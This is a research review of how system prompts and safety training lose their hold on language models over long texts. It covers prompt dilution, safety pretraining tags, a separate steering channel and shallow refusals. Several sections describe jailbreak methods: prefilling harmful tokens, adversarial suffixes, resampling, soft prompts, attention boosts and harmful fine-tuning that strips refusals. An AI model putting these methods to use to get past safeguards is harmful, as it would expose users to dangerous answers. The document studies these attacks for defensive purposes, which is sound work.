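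The theorem has two main conditions. First, attention scores must stay below a fixed limit. The standard design guarantees this, but LaPA² breaks the condition because its bonus grows as the text gets longer. Second, the vectors that enter the network's normalisation steps must stay away from zero. Xiang checked this on sequences of about 1,000 tokens but has not proved it for all texts. The theorem also does not cover some designs, such as models in which each token can attend only to a window of recent text.

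For real models, the bound is far too loose to predict anything at the lengths Xiang measured. With 12 layers and 1,024 tokens, the logarithmic factor alone is about $10^{14}$. The constant is also huge, because the proof must cover the case where the prompt tokens have the highest attention scores. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the highest and lowest scores typically differ by 17 or 18. Softmax turns a gap of 17 into a weight ratio of $e^{17}$, or about 24 million, so a 26-token prompt could receive as much attention as hundreds of millions of other tokens combined. Exponents between 0.55 and 0.7 over a thousand tokens therefore neither support nor contradict the theorem.

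That wide range of scores could also let an old instruction keep working. A model could give a rule about poisons almost no attention during a conversation about gardening, then a great deal when someone asks how to make one. Xiang's continuations never return to the subject of the prompt, so the exponents don't show how often this happens.

### The direct path and the relay path

A prompt can influence a later token in two ways. On the direct path, the token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to an earlier continuation token that has already picked up information from the prompt. Relay needs at least two layers, because the earlier token must pick up the information in one layer before the later token can get it in a subsequent layer.

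Suppose a prompt has 25 tokens and attention is spread equally over all tokens so far. At token 1,000 of the continuation, the prompt gets 2.4% of the attention. Earlier tokens gave the prompt a larger share, which was half at token 25. If every token passes on what it received, token 1,000 gets about 9% through the earlier tokens, nearly four times as much as it gets directly.

In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounts for 97% of the late offset in the deepest layers and hardly decays. An equation with one adjustable strength per layer closely reproduces the curves of untrained Pythia-1b. Relay begins to lose information early in training, between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens), and α in the last measured layer rises from 0.41 to 0.68. By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts of the offset partly cancel each other, so either one alone is a poor guide to the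 total.

Attention weights are a poor guide to influence. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt predicted α only between about training steps 512 and 1,000. Before that, the weights did not capture influence relayed through intermediate tokens. Later, much of the weight went to tokens that carry nothing specific to the prompt. Li and colleagues' finding that attention to a system prompt falls across dialogue turns therefore doesn't alone establish how much influence the prompt has lost.

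Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the weights. They raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small GPT-2, OPT and Llama models, but predictions did not improve overall. They confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, though they looked for its effects at distances of up to 90. They also found that attention falls steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levels off, but the speed of the fall didn't predict which models recalled facts best.

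### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang tested whether dilution causes the fading by adding a bonus of $s\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the attention scores of the prompt tokens, where *q* is the position of the current token. At *s* = 1, this bonus offsets the entire decline in attention to the prompt that would occur if the model attended equally to all tokens. LaPA² uses a bonus of nearly the same form.

The bonus might change the hidden states just by disturbing the network, so Xiang also ran a placebo that gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text at the start of the continuation. The table shows α in the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m and the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

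| Strength *s* | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

When the text grows ten times longer, 22% of the offset remains without a boost, 33% with a half-strength boost, and 56% with a full-strength boost. The placebo also slowed the fading a little, probably because the boosted tokens came right after the prompt and relayed some of its information. Lowering α to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 10.3% with the placebo but only 2.6% with the prompt boost. This is good evidence that attention to the prompt matters and that the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

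When Xiang also fitted a separate strength for each attention head, the decline stopped completely (α = −0.01), but perplexity rose by 140% or more. A network this disrupted may no longer work as it did before, so the result shows only that the fading disappears when the dilution does. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks.

How much the boost raises perplexity also depends on the text. In a small preliminary run, the full boost raised perplexity by 14.0% on human-written passages but by 8.3% on text the model had generated from the prompt. Extra attention to a prompt does less harm when the prompt is relevant to what comes next.

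### What lasts in the model's own text

In real use, the model writes the continuation itself, so the prompt can also affect later text through the words it has already influenced. Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two prompts a text had started from. The classifier's only input was token counts from a short window of 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia.

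After 512 tokens, a classifier that only counts tokens could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance is 50%. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a switch to the style of a news report, though such a classifier could easily miss traces of style. These results come from three scenes with 32 texts per prompt.

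The prompt's language persisted because the text itself carried it forward, not because the model retained it better. With the continuation held fixed, the offset between an English and a French prompt shrank almost as fast as the offset for a single changed word. The text can also switch language by chance. In Qwen, 4 to 11 of the 32 texts per scene switched, mostly to Chinese.

Xiang did not test safety instructions, so any comparison with them is an inference. An instruction to stay polite affects nearly every sentence and probably behaves like language. A ban on giving drug doses is more like a detail, because it leaves no trace in the text of a conversation about other subjects.

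*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, models debugged a web application and were told to follow eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 20% at turn 25. But it included a required incident number in every tested reply, and each of those replies gave it another example to copy.

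The contrast did not hold for every rule or model. The same model almost always obeyed bans on the first person and on the word "however", and Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule. Breaking a ban also gives the model an example to copy, so one early bullet point may lead to more. Safety training often reinforces bans on harmful content, but Gamage has not yet tested those.

### Keeping an instruction in force

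Xiang then tested the attention boost on an actual instruction, "answer only in French", in two small Qwen2.5 chat models writing single replies of 2,048 tokens. At half strength, the growing boost raised the share of replies fully in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. Xiang doesn't say how many replies these percentages are based on.

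As a side effect of the boost, the larger model wrote about the instruction in the second half of between 56% and 69% of its outputs, up from 19%. Xiang had forced the model to keep writing to the full length, and much of this text was filler written after the story had ended.

A second test let replies end naturally. A user asked in English for the next chapter of a story over eight turns, in 32 conversations per condition. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

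| Boost to the system prompt | Conversations fully in French | French share in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81–87% (all turns after the first) |
| Growing, weaker | 84% | 90% |
| Constant, weaker | 84% | 94% |
| Growing, stronger | 91% | 96% |
| Constant, stronger | 88% | 94% |

With 32 conversations, the gap between 91% and 88% is one conversation. Even the gap between no boost and the best result is only four conversations, which could be chance. In the single replies, a constant boost of the same average strength did as well as the growing one and produced less talk about the instruction. Extra attention probably helps, but there is no sign that it has to grow with the text. Yang and colleagues' mixed results at 256 tokens are consistent with this.

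On the larger Llama 3 8B Instruct, the constant boost that Guardieiro and colleagues tested raised compliance from 69% to 88% for instructions to express an emotion, with little loss of fluency. It also raised the success rate from 0% to 59% for jailbreak instructions, which are meant to get the model to answer harmful requests. An attacker who can change the model's attention could therefore use a boost to strengthen a harmful instruction.

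### Does the influence level off?

Xiang's power law keeps falling for as long as the text grows. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, fit a different curve, in which influence drops quickly and then levels off above zero. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, with prompts such as "Please write a poem about a rabbit." They then fed each poem back after a prompt that asked for a rating, and measured how much the probability of each token changed. Over positions 10 to 100, the average change *y* at position *x* was

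$$y=0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x}+0.0016$$

The first term halves about every 84 tokens, and the second is the floor. The 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0 to 0.0165, so the data are consistent with no floor or with one ten times as high as the estimate. A 90-token window covers just over one halving, too short to show where the curve levels off.

The floor was clearer for other prompts. When the original prompt was a parent's request for a poem for their child, the first term halved about every 17 tokens, and the floor was 0.021 (interval 0.019 to 0.023). In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, changing from a writing prompt to a rating prompt still made more difference at the end of the poem than rewording the writing prompt. However, Marklová and colleagues assumed an exponential curve and did not compare it with a power law.

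The next table extends each curve to longer texts and sets its value at token 100 to 100%. Xiang measures hidden states, while Marklová and colleagues measure probabilities, so only the curves' shapes are comparable.

| Length in tokens | Power law, α = 0.6 | Exponential with fitted floor | Same exponential, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 8% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 8% | about 0% |
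| 100,000 | 1.6% | 8% | about 0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the power law predicts more remaining influence than the exponential with a floor, but beyond about 6,600 tokens it predicts less. For the parent's request, the exponential has almost reached its floor by token 100, so it predicts hardly any further loss. An operator who expected a floor would worry mainly about whether it was high enough. Under a power law, influence eventually falls below any fixed level, and the operator would need to repeat the prompt.

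The existing data aren't enough to tell which is right. The two studies overlap only below 100 tokens, where the curves are hard to tell apart. Xiang's longer measurements are evidence against an exponential without a floor, which would leave almost no influence at 1,000 tokens. If the offset were approaching a floor, α would decline steadily. It didn't do so in the deeper layers of trained Pythia, measured up to 1,920 tokens. But in trained Qwen2.5-0.5B the fading slowed, and α was only 0.23 to 0.57 over the last doubling of length, up to 2,048 tokens. Xiang attributes the slowdown in the first layer to attention that swings about 30% above and below the expected 1/*t* decline. The slowdown in the deeper layers has no clear explanation yet.

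*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) offers indirect support for a power law. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to measure how much the order of earlier words helps to predict later ones. Across ten collections of text, the benefit fell roughly as 1/*d* with distance *d*, up to about 1,000 tokens, and a power law fitted better than a simple exponential in all ten. But this is a property of ordinary language, and an instruction may behave differently. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that the gap between a model and a reference policy fluctuates around a stable level over the turns of a conversation, which looks more like a floor than a power law.

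Xiang's theorem rules out a permanent floor on a prompt's influence for any model that meets its conditions, as long as the text is the same under both prompts. It still allows a plateau lasting hundreds of millions of tokens, which no user could distinguish from a floor.

All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model in Xiang's experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponents come only from models without instruction tuning, on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Marklová and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, but over only 100 tokens. Deployed chatbots are much larger and are trained to follow system prompts, which Xiang notes could change how fast a prompt's influence fades. Operators cannot yet use either curve to predict how much influence a system prompt will have after 100,000 tokens.

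## Safety tags learned in pretraining

The instructions Xiang tested were ordinary sentences. Developers can instead build safety labels into the training data, so that a model sees the same label next to the same kind of text millions of times. Such a label might last longer than a written instruction, but there is little evidence either way, because the newer designs check the label or supply it again as the text grows instead of relying on a single label to last.

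### One good tag at the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied CTRL's idea of labelled training text to safety. They split web documents into sentences and had a classifier estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic. Sentences below a threshold got a good tag in front, and the rest got a bad tag. The model then learned to predict tags and sentences together by maximising

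$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n)$$

Here $x^i$ is the *i*-th sentence, $c^i$ is its tag, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the whole sequence. Tagging lets the model learn from toxic sentences as examples of what follows a bad tag, whereas filtering would throw them away.

The researchers started each generation with the good tag. Their models had only 124 million parameters. In 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained the ordinary way. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's errors. The tags did little harm to general language ability.

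*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, adds that the researchers blocked both tags during generation in the toxicity task. The good tag therefore appeared only once, although every training sentence had its own tag. From the second sentence on, the model had to infer from the text so far what kind of sentence came next. In the task of writing tidy Python code, by contrast, the model could write a new good tag before each line. A sample of 128 tokens is only a handful of sentences, so the low toxicity scores don't show that one tag would keep working for pages.

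The tag did less well against deliberate pressure. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts meant to draw out toxic text, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples for each new round. After ten rounds, the tagged model's toxicity score was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but the scores of all the safety-trained models kept rising without clearly levelling off.

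Tags worked better when the model saw them throughout pretraining than when it saw them only in the last 10% or 50%. In a similar experiment on leaking personal information, the adversary needed ten rounds to push the model that saw tags throughout to the score that a model that saw them only later reached after one round.

### A warning tag checked at every token

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a tag that marks only unsafe text. The system monitors how likely the model is to produce this tag, rather than putting it in the prompt.

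For training, classifiers rate web text on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. Maini and colleagues insert the warning tag into unsafe segments at random positions that make up 5% of the length, and never into safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% gave worse results. If a model learned this pattern perfectly, the probability of the tag coming next would be roughly

$$P(\text{tag}\mid c)\;\approx\;0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid c)$$

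The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of how likely the text so far is to be unsafe. Safe Beam Search uses this estimate to choose between continuations. Ordinary beam search develops several partial texts, called beams, in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The safe version adds a filter, and each step works as follows:

1. Extend each of the *k* beams with several likely next tokens, and compute the total probability of each resulting candidate.
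2. For each candidate, look one token ahead and record the probability of the warning tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. From the remaining half, keep the *k* candidates with the highest total probability.

When the text is complete, the search returns the most probable surviving beam. Suppose *k* is 2 and four candidates have total probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, with tag probabilities of 4%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. Safe Beam Search discards the first and last, which have the highest tag probabilities, and keeps the middle two.

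The filter runs at every token, so this method doesn't rely on a single prefix staying effective until token 200. But its safety estimate could still weaken as the text gets longer. Unsafe training text had a tag about every 20 tokens, so only 0.6% of 100-token unsafe passages would contain none. An ideal predictor would therefore treat a long stretch without tags as strong evidence that the text is safe. This would lower the odds of "unsafe" by the same factor for every candidate, so their ranking wouldn't change, but an alarm triggered at a fixed tag probability might stop working. Maini and colleagues report no test of this.

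The filter always discards exactly half of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, one of the least suspicious still goes through. If all are harmless, the search discards good continuations needlessly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, also counts replies that end because the model produced the tag itself. A chatbot could replace such a reply with a standard refusal.

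### How much the tag contributes

Maini and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but much of that drop came from other changes to the training data, not from tags. They also rewrote unsafe web pages as explanations of the danger, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and added moral education texts.

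They measured attack success after ordinary safety training followed by finetuning on school maths problems, which is harmless in itself but tends to erode refusals. Before the maths finetuning, even the model with ordinary pretraining answered only 1.6% of harmful requests. The table shows the rates afterwards, and each row from the third on adds to the one above.

| Pretraining data and method | Attack success rate |
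|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text rated fully safe | 43.8% |
| + rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 23.0% |
| + warning tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made things worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise harmful material. All the data changes together removed 15.8 points, and the tag with its search removed another 14.7, about half of the total reduction. For the model with all the data changes (the fifth row), the paper's text gives 20.0% instead of 23.0%. With that figure, the tag and search would account for 38% of the reduction.

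The tag itself could account for an even smaller share of the effect, because the last step also replaces random sampling with beam search, and the comparison doesn't include beam search without the filter. It also doesn't include a model pretrained with tags but without rewritten data, so the tag might have a larger or smaller effect on its own than as a final addition.

Another comparison suggests that the tag has to be in the pretraining data. Attack success after the maths finetuning was about 8% when the model saw tags from pretraining onwards, and about 30% when it had standard pretraining and saw tags only in instruction tuning. However, 8% is also the result for the complete method, so the model with tags in pretraining probably had the rewritten data as well. If so, the 22-point gap overstates how much it matters when the model learns the tag.

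Sam and colleagues tested the timing more directly by starting all the safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Safe Beam Search generally worked best when the measures started at 0%, which gives the model the most time to connect the tag with unsafe text. But models whose safety measures started at 20% or 60% were better at resisting automatically optimised adversarial suffixes. Starting early also led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. These tests cut replies off at 256 tokens, so they provide no evidence about long outputs.

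### Whoever writes the context sets the label

Castillo and colleagues object to any design where the model has to infer a text's type from the text itself, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example in the introduction.

Suppose the word "lol" has a probability of 0.01% in Wikipedia text and 2% in Reddit text, and the model starts out 95% sure that it is reading Wikipedia. It gives "lol" a probability of about 0.11%. A user now adds four sentences, each four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds go from 19 to 1 for Wikipedia to 19 to 256, so the model is only 7% sure of Wikipedia, and the probability of "lol" rises to about 1.9%. (The numbers are invented.)

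If the model receives the label "Wikipedia" as a separate input, it predicts $P(v\mid \text{Wikipedia},c)$ alone instead of weighing one source against the other. With the label fixed, the user can't change the model's estimate of the source, so ideally "lol" stays at 0.01% however much the user writes in the style of Reddit. But the prediction still depends on the text *c*. A Wikipedia article can quote a Reddit thread, for example, and a model with the right label may still continue the quotation.

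The objection applies to Korbak and colleagues' good tag from the second sentence on, when the model has no current tag and must estimate which one applies. It also applies to the warning tag, whose probability is such an estimate. Safe Beam Search is partly protected because a misleading prompt affects all candidates and the filter only compares them with each other. But if the prompt makes every likely continuation harmful, the filter has no safe candidate to select.

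### A control channel that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues' own model, MANCELLE, receives its labels through a separate channel. The labels cover far more than safe and unsafe. They come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as talk about electrical circuits. After dropping unreliable features and merging similar ones, the researchers had 844 labels for their 3-billion-parameter model.

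The model has an encoder that reads the labels for a stretch of text, each marked as present or absent, and a decoder that generates the text. The decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, which is attention from one network to another. The encoder receives nothing back from the decoder, so the text can't alter its representation of the labels. By contrast, models trained to prioritize system prompts usually still process instructions and user text in the same stream of tokens.

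In pretraining, each segment of about 256 tokens came with labels computed from its own text. The labels contained information about words the decoder had not yet seen, so using them could improve its predictions. Castillo and colleagues also cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next. In an experiment with smaller models, this splicing increased steerability by 12.2% at full strength without reducing fluency.

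For conversations, segments shrink to about 64 tokens, or roughly two sentences, and each segment gets new labels. While generating a segment, the decoder attends only to that segment's labels, at most 96 of them. Since this limit doesn't grow with the conversation, a longer conversation can't dilute the labels' share of cross-attention. The growing text could still outweigh the labels elsewhere in the network.

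Without steering, MANCELLE predicts the labels for the next segment from the text so far, which brings back the problem of inferred labels. An operator can blend these predictions with fixed labels for a desired concept, at a strength from 0 (only predicted labels) to 6 (only fixed labels). The text stops influencing the labels only at strength 6, and lower settings steer much less. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the replies scored 0.27 at strength 0, 0.37 at 3, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Castillo and colleagues ran all their attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model at strength 6.

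### Steering strength, fluency and resistance

The researchers tested steering with AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must answer an ordinary question while including an unrelated concept. A language model scores each reply on the concept, instruction-following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. Its concept scores matched human ratings exactly in 60% of cases, while pairs of human raters agreed in 54%.

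Castillo and colleagues then tried to remove the concept by adding text to the request. In the first attack, a language model proposed and refined the added text. In the second, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The third and harshest attack used soft prompts, which are vectors optimised with full access to the model. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained after the first and third attacks, and how many successfully steered concepts the trained attacker broke while leaving the reply readable.

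| Model and steering method | Concept | Fluency | Kept, refined text | Broken, trained attacker | Kept, soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt, extra training | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
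| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Without attacks, MANCELLE doesn't clearly steer better than a written prompt. Its lead over prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the margin of error, and its replies are much less fluent than theirs. Both models had over 20 times as much pretraining, which probably explains part of the difference in quality.

The separate channel makes a clear difference under attack. Prompts for Qwen and SmolLM3 lost about three quarters or more of their effect to refined text, while MANCELLE lost about a tenth. The Qwen and SmolLM3 replies also became more fluent as the concept disappeared.

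Pythia is a fairer comparison, because it is about as large as MANCELLE and had a similar amount of pretraining. A plain prompt hardly steered it, with a concept score of 0.45. After extra training on conversations in which the prompt named the concept, it scored 1.61, the highest score of all. It also stayed ahead of MANCELLE after the refined-text attack, at 1.41 against 1.23. But it fell behind under the trained attacker, at 1.14 against 1.33, and under soft prompts, at 0.56 against 1.06. Teaching a model to follow steering prompts therefore works well against the mildest attack but fails against the stronger ones.

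### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia and MANCELLE differ in more than the control channel, so Castillo and colleagues also trained a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data with the same recipe. MANCELLE scored 1.51 for the concept and 0.85 for fluency. The ordinary model scored 0.76 and 0.89 with a written prompt, and 0.93 and 0.98 when finetuned separately for each concept. After the attacks on the input, MANCELLE scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

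This is strong evidence that the design and its training make steering more powerful, but weaker evidence about resistance, because both models kept a similar percentage of their original scores. Steering had little effect on the ordinary model to begin with. That model also never got the extra training with steering prompts that raised Pythia's score from 0.45 to 1.61, so the comparison at this size leaves out the strongest rival method.

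The small MANCELLE's steerability also came with weaker general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the ordinary model scored 30.0%. A third model, with the same decoder as MANCELLE but no encoder or cross-attention, scored 29.0%. The larger MANCELLE trails Pythia slightly on most benchmarks, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to nearly ten passes over the same training data. Repetition can't explain the gap at 400 million parameters, where all the models trained on the same data. Imperfect label predictions may be part of the reason. An older version of the larger model did far better when it received labels computed from the correct answers, although those labels also leaked the answers.

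### Access to the channel and longer outputs

MANCELLE's resistance depends on keeping attackers out of its internals. For each input token, the model adds learned vectors to half of its attention layers. When the soft-prompt attack could set these vectors freely, only 28% of the steering remained. Another attack, which subtracted the concept from the model's internal activity, removed up to 39% of MANCELLE's steering while preserving at least 80% of its fluency. That is about as much steering as it removed from some ordinary methods. Someone who could choose the labels wouldn't need an attack, because the channel carries whatever labels it receives. The operator would then have as much trouble changing the model's behavior with text as attackers have now.

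Safety rules also tend to be about what to avoid. Reversing the labels for a concept effectively steered the model away from it, but describing in words what to avoid pushed the model towards it, apparently because the description still selected labels related to the concept. An operator who typed "no medical advice" into such a system might therefore get more medical advice.

Castillo and colleagues did not measure whether steering persists over long outputs. Each reply in the AxBench tests answered a single instruction in at most 128 tokens, so the labels were renewed only about once or twice. The concepts were neutral subjects rather than safety rules, and none of the attacks tried to obtain harmful answers. Renewing the labels every two sentences removes an obvious cause of decay, but the 3-billion-parameter model's context limit of 2,048 tokens is too short for testing long conversations.

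## Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Most chatbots have neither safety tags nor a separate control channel, and rely largely on refusing harmful requests from the first words of the reply. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B chatbot began 96.7% with "I am unable". Such an opening works as a prefix that the model writes for itself. It very reliably keeps the rest of the reply safe, but it can't protect a reply that has already started differently.

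### An opening that works without safety training

Qi and colleagues measured how much opening with a refusal reduces harmful replies on its own. They forced base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, to begin their replies with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful, for the base models and for the chatbots built from them.

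| Model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, chatbot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, chatbot | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the most effective opening, the base models were almost as safe as the chatbots. Qi and colleagues think base models have already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked. "I apologize" alone worked less well, probably because it can also introduce something else, such as an excuse for a late answer.

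GPT-4 judged whole replies, so a refusal that later turned into a harmful answer should have counted as harmful. The result is good evidence that a refusal seldom wears off once it has begun. Each new sentence of refusal gives the model more text to continue in the same way, as a story that starts in French tends to stay in French. But these figures measure only harm, so a base model that apologised and then rambled would also count as safe.

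### Where safety training changes the predictions

Because the first few words have such a large effect, training could make a model look safe while changing little else. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared each chatbot with its base model on the same set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, where the chatbot predicted the next token much as the base model did.

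They then had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue replies that already began with some of this harmful text. The chatbot gave almost no harmful answers without the text, but it gave them 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens in place, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the damage comes from the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 makes hardly any difference. Even with 40 tokens in place, the chatbot avoided a harmful answer in more than 40% of cases, so its safety training still has some effect later in the reply.

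A harmful opening steers the reply towards harm in the same way that a refusal opening steers it towards refusal. The newest text overrides the safety steering, which hasn't decayed, since the model and the request are unchanged and five tokens are far too few to dilute it.

An attacker who can't write the reply's opening directly may still be able to influence it. Qi and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a request and optimised to make an agreeing first sentence more likely. These drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat 36.5% of the time. Varying the sampling settings and drawing more replies succeeded for 54.9% of the requests. This second method adds no text to the request and works because some replies miss the usual refusal opening by chance.

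### Why training stops at the opening

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product. The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model begins a harmful answer to 50% of requests and completes 90% of the harmful answers it begins. It then gives a harmful answer to 45% of requests. If training lowers the chance of beginning one from 50% to 0.1%, the overall rate falls to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe. But it still completes 90% of the harmful answers it begins, so anyone who supplies the first token of one gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

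The usual training methods do little to change the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and a person writing a good reply to a harmful request refuses at once. Nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses, so the model has no examples of this to imitate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for good ones. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a reply that starts harmfully. Training then has almost no such replies to penalise, so the model's probabilities for later tokens stay roughly as they were.

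If a model's safety depends mostly on the first tokens of its reply, fine-tuning should easily remove it, and protecting those tokens should easily preserve it. Qi and colleagues found that both were true. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the start of the reply.

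They then repeated the fine-tuning with a different objective, which holds each token's probability close to that of the original chatbot, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original chatbot, training pushes its probability up less strongly, and this push weakens faster when $\beta_t$ is large. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. With these settings, training on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective.

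The constraint also helped when the training data were harmless. Fine-tuning on a summarisation dataset raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the constraint and to 3.2% with it. The constraint lowered the quality score for the summaries only from 51.7 to 50.1, but it lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

### Training a model to turn back

Protecting the opening preserves a shallow refusal but doesn't make it any deeper. For that, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model sees the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal next:

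$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The second term trains the model to give the same answers *y′* to harmless requests *x′* as it did before this training, which keeps it from becoming less useful or refusing everything. The weight α was 0.2. Half the time *k* was zero, which made the example an ordinary refusal, and otherwise *k* was a random number from 1 to 100.

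The resulting texts read oddly, because the reply breaks off and refuses without any transition. This is also why such examples are missing from ordinary training data. Only 256 of them were enough to produce large changes:

| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
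| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training reached further into the reply. The chatbot remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of the time in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The improvement was smallest against the optimised suffixes, perhaps because they change the request as well as the opening of the reply.

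*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo et al., 2026) applied the same training to the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate of harmful answers fell from 81.5% to 0.6% when the response began with 10 harmful tokens, and from 68.5% to 0.6% when it began with 40. Before the training, longer harmful openings were somewhat less effective than short ones, the reverse of the Llama-2 result, so more harmful text doesn't always increase the danger.

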